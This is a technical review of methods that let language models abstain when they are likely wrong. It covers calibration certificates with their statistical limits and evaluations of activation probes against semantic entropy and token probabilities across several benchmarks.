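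Because the models' base errors differ so much, most targets are fractions of each model's base error, which Balaji estimated from the training problems. A target equal to the base error doesn't require any abstention, so it only tests whether the procedure can confirm that the model already meets it. A target of three quarters of the base error requires the rule to remove some wrong answers, but it can still be loose. For the weakest model, it allows 48% of the answers to be wrong.

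### The certificate step by step

The standard procedure works as follows:

1. Fix up to 20 evenly spaced positions in a ranked list, none of them above the tenth place.
2. Sort the calibration solutions by score, with the highest first.
3. At each position k, count the errors e among the m = k − 1 solutions ranked above it.
4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate for each position.
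5. Among the positions whose limit is at most α, choose the one furthest down the list. The score at that position becomes the threshold, and the rule accepts new solutions that score above it. If no position qualifies, there is no certificate.

With G positions, the limit in step 4 is the error rate p that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(m, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ/G.

The left side is the chance of seeing e or fewer errors in m answers when the true error rate is p. Dividing δ by G (the Bonferroni correction) ensures that the chance of any of the G limits being too low is at most δ. The count in step 3 excludes the solution at position k, whose score sets the threshold.

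Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same limit but searched for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes only 13 tests for 5,000 calibration images. The labels from earlier tests determine which threshold comes next, but their proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed. Balaji's positions avoid this problem because they are chosen in advance.

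A different confidence limit wouldn't help. The Clopper–Pearson limit comes from the most powerful test for right-or-wrong answers that doesn't add randomness. Balaji compared it with two of the alternatives that Kotte used, on 21 combinations of seven models and three signals (confidence, the Jacobian lens and the probe). With the target at the base error, coverage averaged 21% with Clopper–Pearson, 16% with Hoeffding–Bentkus and 9% with a betting bound. Neither alternative did better than Clopper–Pearson on any combination.

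### How many correct answers a certificate needs

If there are no errors above the threshold, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ᵐ = δ/G. The limit is then at most α only if the number of accepted calibration answers is at least

log(G/δ) / −log(1 − α), rounded up.

When α and δ are both 10% and there are 20 cut-offs, this is 5.298/0.1054, or 50.3, so a certificate requires at least 51 accepted answers with no errors. With one cut-off, it requires at least 22. The table gives the minimum for other targets, with δ at 10%.

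| Target error rate | 1 cut-off | 10 cut-offs | 20 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 104 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 51 |
| 15% | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| 20% | 11 | 21 | 24 |
| 30% | 7 | 13 | 15 |

With 20 cut-offs and a 10% target, one error among the accepted answers raises the minimum number of accepted answers needed from 51 to 72, and two errors raise it to 90. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, certification requires about 195 accepted answers, more than any of Balaji's calibration sets contains. These counts exclude the answers that the rule declines, so a rule that accepts a third of the answers needs about 153 labels to get 51 accepted ones.

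Qwen3-8B shows how hard this is for an accurate model. It got about 9% of the problems wrong and had 74 calibration problems. Even with a target equal to its base error, a certificate needed 58 accepted answers without an error, so the score had to rank all of the roughly seven errors in the calibration set among the lowest 16 answers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.67 for this model and produced a certificate in only 5% of the random splits. By contrast, Geifman and El-Yaniv had 5,000 images. A certificate for a 1% error rate with δ at 0.1% takes at least 943 accepted images, and they obtained one while still covering 78% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

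Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, report a similar pattern with larger calibration sets and no probe. They study models that must solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens. They score each written answer by the average negative log-probability of the least likely tenth of its tokens. They test ten cut-offs, so the middle column of the table applies.

Chen and Li had 500 calibration problems from DAPO, a set of problems with whole-number answers, and obtained 49 certificates in 72 attempts. Out of 18 attempts at each target, they obtained 4 certificates at 10%, 12 at 15%, 15 at 20%, and 18 at 30%. In most of the 30% cases, fewer than 30% of the submitted answers were wrong to begin with. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, with 300 for calibration, they obtained only 3 certificates in 72 attempts, all at the 30% target. All 52 certified thresholds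 met their targets on the test problems. Chen and Li note that they can't show they chose the DAPO cut-offs independently of the calibration labels, so the formal guarantee is secure only for Omni-MATH.

The minimum also limits certificates outside mathematics. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), about 200 calibration documents gave no coverage at a 5% target, 3% at 10%, 12% at 15% and 29% at 20%.

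The version of conformal selection that Balaji tested has a similar problem. With n₀ wrong answers in the calibration set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n₀ + 1). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure must then accept at least m/(α(n₀ + 1)) of the m new answers or none at all. With 25 calibration errors and a 10% target, that minimum is 38.5% of the batch. The minimum is higher for more accurate models because they make fewer errors. Qwen3-8B made six or seven. With six, the procedure would have had to accept at least 79 answers from a batch of 55, so it could not accept any.

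That failure depends on the choice of p-value. Gui and colleagues calculate theirs by dividing by the size of the whole calibration set plus one, which would reduce the minimum for Qwen3-8B from 79 answers to eight or nine.

### When most issued certificates are wrong

Under an (α, δ) guarantee, issuing no certificate counts as a success. But an operator uses only the certificates that the procedure issues. If it issues one with probability P, then

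P(wrong | issued) = P(issued and wrong) / P ≤ δ/P.

With δ at 10%, a procedure that issues a certificate half the time may be wrong in up to 20% of its certificates. If it issues one 20% of the time, up to half may be wrong, and if it issues one 10% of the time or less, all may be wrong. Balaji shows that a procedure can reach this limit. For example, a procedure could ignore the labels and accept all answers in 10% of runs and none in the rest. If the model's base error is above the target, every certificate is wrong, yet the procedure satisfies the guarantee.

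Balaji tested the standard procedure on simulated scores, drawn from two overlapping normal distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, so the true selective risk is known at every threshold. The table gives the results for 20,000 simulated calibration sets per row, with 20 thresholds and δ at 10%.

| Base error | AUROC | Calibration problems | Target | Certificate issued | Issued and wrong | Wrong among those issued |
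|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 8% | 9% | 0.19% | 2% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 0.18% | 2% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 16.5% | 12% | 0.20% | 2% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.75% | 2% | 0.27% | 15% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% | both of 2 |

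The procedure failed in at most 0.3% of all draws, far below the permitted 10%. In the row with 69%, however, it issued about 72 certificates in 20,000 draws, and about 50 of them were wrong.

This is because, with an 11% target, a certificate needs at least 46 accepted answers without an error, which is 59% of the 78 calibration problems. In the simulated population, the true error rate reaches 11% at about 60% coverage. Even the smallest set that could qualify for a certificate therefore had a true error rate close to the target, so only an unusually lucky sample could pass.

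In the seven settings with more than two failures, the true error rate behind a wrong certificate was typically only 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, so a certificate for 11% might correspond to a true error rate of a little over 12%. Almost every certificate issued in the first row was right, which is reassuring because that row resembles the best probe in the study.

The danger is greatest when a certificate is rarely issued, but someone with a single calibration set can't tell how often one would be. Balaji therefore recommends reporting both coverage and the probability of issuing a certificate. That context would have made Dong and Shinnou's result for Vicuna-13B easier to interpret, since few splits produced a threshold and the average error exceeded the target.

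### The probe against the other signals

The next table gives mean coverage under the standard procedure. Balaji repeated the evaluation 1,000 times per model with different splits, and a split without a certificate counts as zero coverage.

| Model | Calibration problems | Base error | Confidence, target at base error | Probe, target at base error | Confidence, target at ¾ of base error | Probe, target at ¾ of base error |
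|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 158 | 64% | 22% | 49% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 16% | 39% | 72% | 11% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 34% | 33% | 34% | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78 | 21% | 9% | 21% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 22% | 15% | 23% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 10% | 20% | 31% | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 9% | 2% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

With the target error set to the base error, the probe had higher coverage than both confidence and the Jacobian lens for all seven models. Its coverage averaged 33%, compared with 20% for confidence and 10% for the lens. Balaji reports geometric mean ratios of the probe's coverage to the others' of 1.8 for confidence and 3.3 for the lens.

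At three quarters of the base error, the ratios rise to 3.1 and 8.5, but average coverage is only 10% for the probe, 4% for confidence and 1% for the lens. A geometric mean gives an increase from 0.2% to 0.4% the same weight as one from 20% to 40%, so the larger ratios don't mean the probe became more useful. For OLMo, confidence did slightly better than the probe at this target.

The averages also include splits where the procedure issued no certificate and so accepted no answers. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's 39% means that the procedure issued a certificate in 62% of the splits and accepted about 63% of the answers in those splits. A perfect score would have had to decline fewer than 5% of them. In 15 of the 21 combinations, the procedure issued a certificate in at most 10% of the splits, so the guarantee alone doesn't rule out that all of those certificates were wrong.

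Fixed targets lead to similar conclusions. At a 10% target, coverage for Qwen3.5-4B was 15% with the probe and 1.4% with confidence. At a 5% target, coverage was below 0.1% for every model and signal. Certification at 5% requires 104 accepted answers without an error, and four of the seven calibration sets were smaller than that.

Coverage depended more on how well the score separated correct from incorrect answers than on the model's accuracy. Across the seven models, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the score's AUROC, for both the probe and confidence. Its correlation with accuracy was about −0.4 and not statistically significant. With so few models, this is only a rough indication.

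The probe may have done better because the activations contain information that the readable features lack, or because the probe estimates the same information more accurately. To find out, Balaji tried to reconstruct the probe's score with a linear regression on 119 readable features, made up of the features of the four readable signals and three measures of the solution's length. On new problems, the reconstruction had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the probe. The part of the probe's score that the regression couldn't explain had an AUROC of 0.66 alone. A linear model of the readable features therefore couldn't reproduce the probe's advantage, though a nonlinear model might recover more of it.

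This test is easy to get wrong, because a probe's scores on its own training examples are nearly the same as the labels. A regression fitted to those scores learns to predict correctness instead of the probe's output. When Balaji used scores from training examples, the part that the regression left unexplained had an AUROC of only 0.54, which would have suggested that the probe added almost nothing. The main analysis used scores from probes that hadn't been trained on the example being scored.

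The same analysis also compares the probe with a classifier trained on all 119 readable features at once, which is a fairer test. With the target set at the base error, average coverage was 36% for the probe and 24% for the readable classifier, a ratio of about 1.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the readable classifier did better, with 21% coverage compared with the probe's 18%. The probe's average advantage in this study is therefore smaller than the comparison with individual signals suggests.

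It also rests on limited evidence. Balaji is the only author, all the models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the coverage results come from one benchmark and one prompt format. The 1,000 splits reuse the same few hundred problems, so they don't show how much the results would change with new ones. For the most accurate model, the training data contained only 4 to 12 wrong solutions, and more of them might have helped the readable signals catch up. The code and data are public, and anyone can rerun the analysis on a laptop in about 70 minutes.

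### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because the 20 tests overlap. The top 60 answers include the top 50, so a lucky sample tends to affect both tests in the same way. This is largely why the standard procedure failed in at most 0.3% of the simulated draws, far below the 10% allowed.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative called fixed-sequence testing, which Kotte also used. The user orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strict to loose, and tests each in turn at the full δ. Any threshold that passes before the first failure is safe to use.

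The procedure doesn't need to divide δ among the tests, because it can fail only by passing one particular test. That test is for the first threshold in the order whose true risk is above α. The procedure must pass it to return that threshold or any later one, and the chance of that is at most δ. This holds even if the risk rises and falls along the sequence.

Fixed-sequence testing requires thresholds that don't depend on the calibration data. The standard procedure uses the calibration scores themselves as thresholds, so they change with every sample. The test also stops immediately if the first threshold accepts too few answers, as with Kotte's finely spaced scores. With nine accepted answers and δ at 10%, for example, no target below 23% can pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points that share δ, and in their test on ImageNet photographs they left out thresholds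 that fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images passed.

Balaji's improved procedure, FS-floor, uses the training problems' scores to set thresholds that accept 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of those problems. The sequence starts at a multiple of the minimum count for a single test. Starting at the minimum works badly because one error ends the search. With the target at the base error, starting there gave an average coverage of 13%, compared with 21% for the standard procedure. Balaji therefore chooses a multiple between 1 and 4 by simulation, using the base error and AUROC measured on the training problems. The choice uses no calibration labels, so the guarantee still holds.

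With 154 calibration problems and a target error rate of 12%, a single test needs at least 19 accepted answers. If the multiple is 4, the search starts at a threshold expected to accept at least 76 answers, which here is the one that accepts 50% of the training solutions. If 77 calibration answers pass that threshold, the test succeeds with up to five errors, while the standard procedure with 20 cut-offs would allow only two. If the test succeeds, the search moves on to the 52% threshold, then 54%, until a test fails.

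FS-floor had higher coverage than the standard procedure for all 21 combinations of model and signal, at each of three targets. The averages were:

| Target | Coverage, standard | Coverage, FS-floor | Certificate issued, standard | Certificate issued, FS-floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base error | 21% | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| ¾ of base error | 5% | 16% | 10% | 28% |
| ½ of base error | 0.4% | 3% | 1% | 7% |

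These figures include the two weaker signals as well as the probe. At three quarters of the base error, the number of combinations with at least 10% coverage rose from 2 to 11.

Simpler changes achieved part of the gain. Cutting the positions in the standard procedure from 20 to 5 raised coverage at that target from 5% to 7%. Testing only the starting threshold of FS-floor gave 10%, and continuing the sequence gave the full 16%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses formal proof search to check answers, includes a variant similar to the single test that needs no correction because it chooses one threshold on separate development data.

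FS-floor uses more of the permitted failure rate than the standard procedure, failing in up to 5.5% of all simulated draws, within the 10% allowed. Because it issues certificates more often, a smaller share of them are wrong in the worst cases. With a base error of 16%, an AUROC of 0.71 and an 8% target, 52% of the standard procedure's certificates were wrong. FS-floor issued a certificate in 12% of draws, and roughly 18% of those certificates were wrong. That share is much lower, but still above the 10% an operator might expect among issued certificates.

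### What more labels would achieve

Before anyone labels the calibration set, the simulation that sets the starting point can also predict the probability of getting a certificate. At three quarters of the base error, the actual probability averaged 28%, and the predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average. They ranked the 21 combinations fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. An operator could use these predictions to decide whether labelling is worthwhile.

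Balaji also simulated larger calibration sets for a model with a base error of 16% and a target of 12%. When the AUROC was 0.76, FS-floor issued a certificate in most draws from about 200 problems and reached 50% coverage at about 500. When the AUROC was 0.66, coverage stayed below 50% even with 3,000 problems. If the true risk at every threshold were known, the rule could answer 88% of the questions in the first case and 72% in the second.

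FS-floor improves on the standard procedure mostly for sets of fewer than a few hundred problems. With larger sets, the quality of the score matters more. The probes on these seven models had AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.82, so for some models a few hundred more labels would make the certificate useful, while for others even thousands would leave most questions unanswered.

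## Probes against output uncertainty on trivia, medicine and agent tasks

Balaji's probe had more certified coverage on GSM8K than token probabilities did, but that comparison left out agreement among repeated answers, which is often the strongest output signal. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, by Phillips and colleagues, includes that signal and uses training and test questions from the same datasets, which is the setting where a calibration guarantee applies.

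### A correctness probe against semantic entropy

Four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten so the model has to answer in its own words). For each model and dataset, 700 questions were used for training, 150 for choosing a threshold and 150 for testing. Another language model graded the answers.

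The correctness probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the last token before the answer begins, trained on whether the answer was right. Semantic entropy is computed from ten extra samples. Phillips and colleagues also test a semantic entropy probe, which Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses activations at the same token but is trained to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is above the median. Training it requires ten samples per question but no graded answers, and once trained it needs no sampling. A second logistic regression produces a combined score from the correctness probe's estimate and one entropy score.

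Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, the correctness probe, and the two combined.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 / 0.813 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.642 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 / 0.888 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.709 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.671 / 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 / 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.746 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.755 / 0.789 |
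| Ministral 8B | 0.823 / 0.750 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.759 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.569 / 0.628 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked answers better than the probe for Llama and Ministral, the probe did better for Qwen, and the two tied for Gemma. Semantic entropy did better in eight of the 12 combinations overall, and the probe in three. With only 150 test questions, each figure has a standard error of roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, so a single result such as the probe's 4-point lead for Qwen could easily be due to chance.

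The probe did much better against the answer's average token log-probability, which takes equally little compute. The probe's AUROC was higher in 10 of 12 combinations. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the log-probability was no better than guessing (0.504). With 700 graded answers, a probe was usually a good replacement for token probabilities, but not for sampling ten answers.

### Confidently wrong answers

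Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample, and its AUROC only partly reflects this weakness. For Qwen on TriviaQA, a large group of answers had entropy at or near zero, and many of them were wrong. Phillips and colleagues call these low-entropy errors "confidently wrong".

These ties limit how low the selective risk can go. Suppose 60 of 150 answers have zero entropy and nine of the 60 are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 60, so the error rate can't go below 15%, and with a 10% target the rule must decline every answer. The probe gives these 60 answers different scores. If eight of the nine errors fall in the lower half of its ranking, accepting only the upper half leaves one error in 30, or 3.3%.

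Ministral's results on BioASQ were somewhat similar. The combined score had a slightly lower AUROC than semantic entropy (0.791 against 0.811), but the model answered a useful share of questions with an error rate below 15% only when the score included the probe.

A semantic entropy probe also misses confidently wrong answers, because its training data gives them the same label as confidently right ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate wrong answers from right ones, while probes trained on correctness succeeded. This result does not hold in general, since in Phillips and colleagues' data the semantic entropy probe beat the correctness probe on BioASQ for three of four models. Entropy is a particularly poor guide to correctness on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

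### Combining the scores

Semantic entropy and the correctness probe were only moderately correlated on TriviaQA (0.34 to 0.54), so combining them could improve on both. The combination beat the probe alone in all 12 model–dataset pairs, but it beat semantic entropy alone in only five, all with Qwen or Gemma. The area under the risk–coverage curve improved in seven. Adding the probe to token log-probability raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairs, and adding it to the semantic entropy probe did so in nine. Phillips and colleagues' conclusion that adding a correctness probe generally helps is therefore supported mainly by the results for the weaker entropy scores.

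The clearest exception is MedicalQA, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help. The models got 77% to 83% of these questions wrong, so the probe had only about 120 to 160 right answers to learn from in the 700 training questions. For Ministral, the probe alone was barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.569), and adding it to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628.

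That drop probably also comes from how the combination was trained. A good combination would have given such a weak probe almost no weight and kept an AUROC near 0.77. But Phillips and colleagues trained theirs on the same 700 questions as the probe, where the probe looks more accurate than it is, so the second regression gives the probe too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but consider it mild because they strongly penalize large weights. Scoring each question with a probe that wasn't trained on it, as Balaji did, would take no extra labels and might well turn some of the seven losses into gains.

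### Target calibration error

Phillips and colleagues also measure how closely a rule keeps to its target. For each target α between 5% and 30%, they take the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate among accepted calibration answers is at most α, and then apply it to the test questions. The target calibration error is the average of

|R(α) − α|,

where R(α) is the error rate among accepted test answers. If targets of 10%, 20% and 30% lead to error rates of 16%, 18% and 30%, the deviations are 6, 2 and 0 percentage points, and the target calibration error is 2.7 points.

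Target calibration error is closer to what an operator cares about than AUROC, but it penalizes caution, since at a target of 10% an error rate of 2% counts as much as one of 18%. If the rule accepts nothing, the base error replaces R(α), so a rule that never answers scores badly, even though it would satisfy an (α, δ) guarantee. For Gemma on MedicalQA, the combined score had a target calibration error of 65.7 points. That is close to the base error of 83% minus the average target of 17.5%, so the rule probably answered nothing at any target.

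The threshold has no finite-sample guarantee, and Phillips and colleagues don't claim one. Like Ashok and May, they choose the threshold from an observed rate without a confidence limit. A low target calibration error means the rule stayed close to its targets on one set of 150 test questions.

On TriviaQA, the probe missed its targets by 6.1 points on average and semantic entropy by 8.4, but the probe's advantage comes entirely from Gemma, for which semantic entropy missed by an average of 21.5 points. For the other three models, semantic entropy missed by 3.6 to 4.5 points and the probe by 3.5 to 7.3. Even for Qwen, the example of a model that gives confidently wrong answers, semantic entropy missed by less than the combined score did (4.5 points against 7.7).

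### Multiple-choice questions and larger models

Probes have a weaker baseline to beat on multiple-choice questions, where the usual output signal is the probability of the chosen option. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets of 10,000 questions each. Like Xu and colleagues, they measure how the representation changes from layer to layer. Their eleven measurements per layer include the size of the MLP's contribution and whether it points the same way as the running total. A logistic regression combines these measurements and the option probability into a single score.

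They compare scores by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. The combined score lowered this area in 41 of 45 model-dataset pairs. The largest reduction was for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, from 50.5% to 28.7%. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test where the option probability already worked well, the change was always less than one percentage point.

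A small neural network given the raw activations of every layer also beat the option probability in 44 of 45 combinations. On questions about document summaries, it often did much better than the eleven measurements. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average selective risk on these questions was 42.2% with the option probability, 21.1% with the combined score and 13.0% with the raw activations.

The results for Qwen2.5-72B matter because most studies of probes stop at 8 billion parameters. When its answers were ranked by option probability, selective risk spiked at low coverage on all five datasets, which means that even a model this large got some of its most confident answers wrong. With the combined score, the risk started at zero and stayed low until the model answered roughly half of the questions.

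However, the regression was trained and tuned on 8,000 labelled questions per dataset, while the option probability used no labels. A regression on all four option probabilities could have used the same labels, for instance to learn that a model picks option A too often. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the internal measurements and how much from the labels.

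The probability of a single token can also be a strong signal when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, showed four models a medical exam question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Averaged over four writing styles, the probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of agreement among three samples, and 0.13 to 0.31 higher than that of token entropy. But the probability of "Yes" as the next token did as well as the probe for Llama 3 8B, came within 0.01 of the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B, and fell only 0.04 to 0.05 short of it for two smaller Gemma models.

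Mishra and colleagues suggest that the probe is still faster because it runs before the model generates anything. That advantage is negligible, since the model computes the probability of "Yes" in the same pass over the prompt. That probability also needs no labels. For each model and style, they report the probe's results from the layer that did best on the test questions, which somewhat inflates its figures. The model also didn't produce the answers being judged, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how well a probe finds a model's own mistakes.

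### Agents, judges and forecasters

An agent carries out a task over several steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. Repeating a whole task ten times to check for agreement takes a lot of compute, so a probe could be especially useful here. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested three coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on Bash commands, SQL database queries and Python functions. A program checked whether the agent had succeeded.

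The action probe averages the final-layer activations at the end of each action, reduces them to 64 numbers and applies a logistic regression. The strongest output baseline is also a logistic regression, using 48 features that describe how the token probabilities change during the task. Both use the same labels and data splits, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons available. Each table cell gives the AUROC of the output baseline first, then that of the action probe.

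| Task | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 0.743 / 0.814 | 0.575 / 0.704 | 0.698 / 0.650 |
| SQL | 0.743 / 0.842 | 0.800 / 0.837 | 0.726 / 0.788 |
| Python | 0.655 / 0.711 | 0.684 / 0.718 | 0.645 / 0.784 |

The action probe beat the output baseline in eight of nine cases, with an average lead of 0.064. Mammen and colleagues report that an internal method was best in all nine, but they count the better of two internal methods in each case. The second method, which measures how activations change from step to step, had no average advantage over the baseline. A classifier that reads the transcript would have been a useful addition, because error messages in the transcript may already reveal a failure. The action probe averages over all actions, so its score is available only after the agent has acted, and withholding the result then can't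 undo actions such as deleting a file.

For language models that judge other models' answers, the gains are mostly in calibration. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate whether a judge's verdict was right. On the correctness tasks the probes were trained on, six judges' stated confidence was off by an average of 7 to 21 percentage points, and the probes' estimates by 2 to 8. But an abstention rule needs scores that rank right verdicts above wrong ones, and the probes were only slightly better at this. On JudgeBench, a separate benchmark of 620 answer pairs, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of semantic entropy or stated confidence, averaged over seven judges. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, all three methods were close to chance.

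*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to forecast news events. The probe cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044, but its AUROC was 0.756, compared with 0.758 for the model's stated probability, so a threshold on either score would accept answers of similar quality.

The probe ranked forecasts better than the stated probability did on two general-purpose models, by 0.099 on GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.092 on GLM-4.5-Air. Some of the reasoning that the probe read already contained the answer or a probability, so Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison without those cases. The lead was then 0.055 on GLM-4.7-Flash, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air.

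The difference may arise because training a model to forecast also makes its stated probability more informative. The paper's experiments with competition mathematics fit this idea. For Qwen3-8B, a probe's lead over the best output signal fell from 0.143 to 0.064 after training that rewarded accurate stated confidence. If developers get better at such training, probes may add less.

### What a probe has to beat

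A probe that reads only the question has to beat a classifier that sees only the question's wording. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, at the first layer where the probe became informative, the classifier did at least as well as the probe in 9 of 11 recall cases but only 4 of 13 reasoning cases (counting one tie). The classifier's AUROC for predicting whether a model's sampled answers would disagree was 0.67 to 0.89 on the recall questions, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on GSM8K, where most questions are short word problems about quantities.

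Ghosh and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, but these figures come from a more detailed follow-up that they designed after seeing the first results. Later layers did better than earlier ones. At its best layer, the probe beat the control by an average of 0.07 on recall and 0.15 on reasoning. Both leads are somewhat inflated, because the analysis includes only cases in which some layer beat the control and picks the best layer using the same questions it uses to measure the lead.

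An abstention rule can still use a score based on wording for familiar kinds of question, but anyone can build such a score without access to the activations, even for a commercial model. Most of the studies above lack this control, including the forecasting study, where it would be particularly informative. In that study, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model had done any reasoning. The forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. A classifier applied to the articles might pick up much of that difference.

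Even simpler controls can outperform a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that two probes did worse than a rule based on length in all 20 runs. Length can also raise a score's AUROC without the score getting any better at finding errors. As *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) explains, this happens when the grader tends to mark long answers wrong and the score tends to fall with length.

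A fair comparison also gives every signal the same labels, because a probe is trained on examples of which questions the model gets wrong and raw entropy is not. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe that predicts whether a model is prone to shortcuts in physics problems had an AUROC of 0.76, and a language model acting as judge had 0.48. An entropy baseline fitted to the same kind of labels reached 0.727. The difference of 0.033 between the probe and this baseline, measured on 135 groups of problems, had an interval from −0.074 to 0.141, which includes zero.

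Studies may disagree partly because they used different amounts of labelled data. Phillips and colleagues trained their probe on 700 questions, and it usually did worse than semantic entropy. In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on token probabilities, entropy and hidden states, with 10,000 or more labelled answers per dataset. When TriviaQA questions came with a relevant passage, the network's AUROC for Llama 3 8B was 0.893, compared with 0.735 for semantic entropy. A logistic regression with the same inputs and labels got 0.854, so most of the advantage came from training on those inputs with labels, and some from the more flexible classifier. Semantic entropy also did worse here than in most of Phillips and colleagues' TriviaQA results, so part of the gap may be due to the passages or to how each group implemented semantic entropy.

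The language model that wrote the answers also labeled them for training by comparing each one with a reference. To check the labels, Tong and colleagues had people grade 284 answers, about half of them wrong, and the people agreed with 94% of the model's labels. At 50% coverage, the selective risk was 17.6% with HaluNet, 23.9% with the logistic regression and 24.6% with semantic entropy.

Comparisons should also equalize compute. Generating and scoring 100 answers with Llama 3 8B took Tong and colleagues 98 seconds with HaluNet and 773 seconds with semantic entropy. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones about 1.24 times as well as their probe, but used roughly ten times the compute. A probe therefore succeeds if it matches sampling, but it has to beat token probabilities to justify the labels it needs for training.

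### Where probes win

The clearest advantage of probes is over token probabilities. Probes usually ranked errors better on trivia, biomedical questions, multiple-choice tests and agent tasks, and on agent tasks they did so even when the output baseline was given the same labels. The model computes the activations anyway, so an operator with access to them and several thousand graded answers has little reason to rely on token probabilities alone, except when a question reduces the model's judgment to a single token, as in Mishra and colleagues' medical test.

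On short factual questions, the choice between a probe and repeated sampling depends on how many graded answers are available. With a few hundred, semantic entropy is the safer choice if drawing ten samples per question is practical. With ten thousand, a trained detector that includes activations can outperform it, although that result comes from two models and one research group. For models used as judges and models trained to state their confidence, a probe mainly gives more accurate probabilities, which makes little difference to a rule that chooses its threshold from calibration data.

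Combining the probe with entropy makes most sense when sampling is already in use and many answers tie at zero entropy. Ten samples can't rank those answers, and meeting a strict target depends mostly on them. The probe could be used only to break those ties, which would leave the rest of the entropy ranking intact and avoid the loss seen with Ministral on MedicalQA. Phillips and colleagues didn't test this version, but it would need no second regression, and the certificate would work as it does for any other score fixed in advance.

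## Layer-by-layer scores on exam questions from another subject

Phillips and colleagues trained, calibrated and tested on questions from the same datasets, as most comparisons of probes with output signals do, but real users ask about more than one subject. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Surface Statistics* that internal signals hold up better than output signals when the subject changes. Their method, Layerwise CP, computes word probabilities at every layer of the model and uses them to score answers for split conformal prediction. It doesn't train a probe, so it has no classifier that could fail on a new subject.

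### Measuring the question's effect at every layer

The step that turns the final layer's vector into next-token probabilities also works on earlier layers, where it gives a rougher set of probabilities. Layerwise CP applies it at every layer, twice for each sampled answer, once with the question in the prompt and once without it. If x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the information at layer ℓ is

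I_ℓ = (1/T) · Σ (from t = 1 to T) [log p_ℓ(yₜ | earlier tokens, x) − log p_ℓ(yₜ | earlier tokens)].

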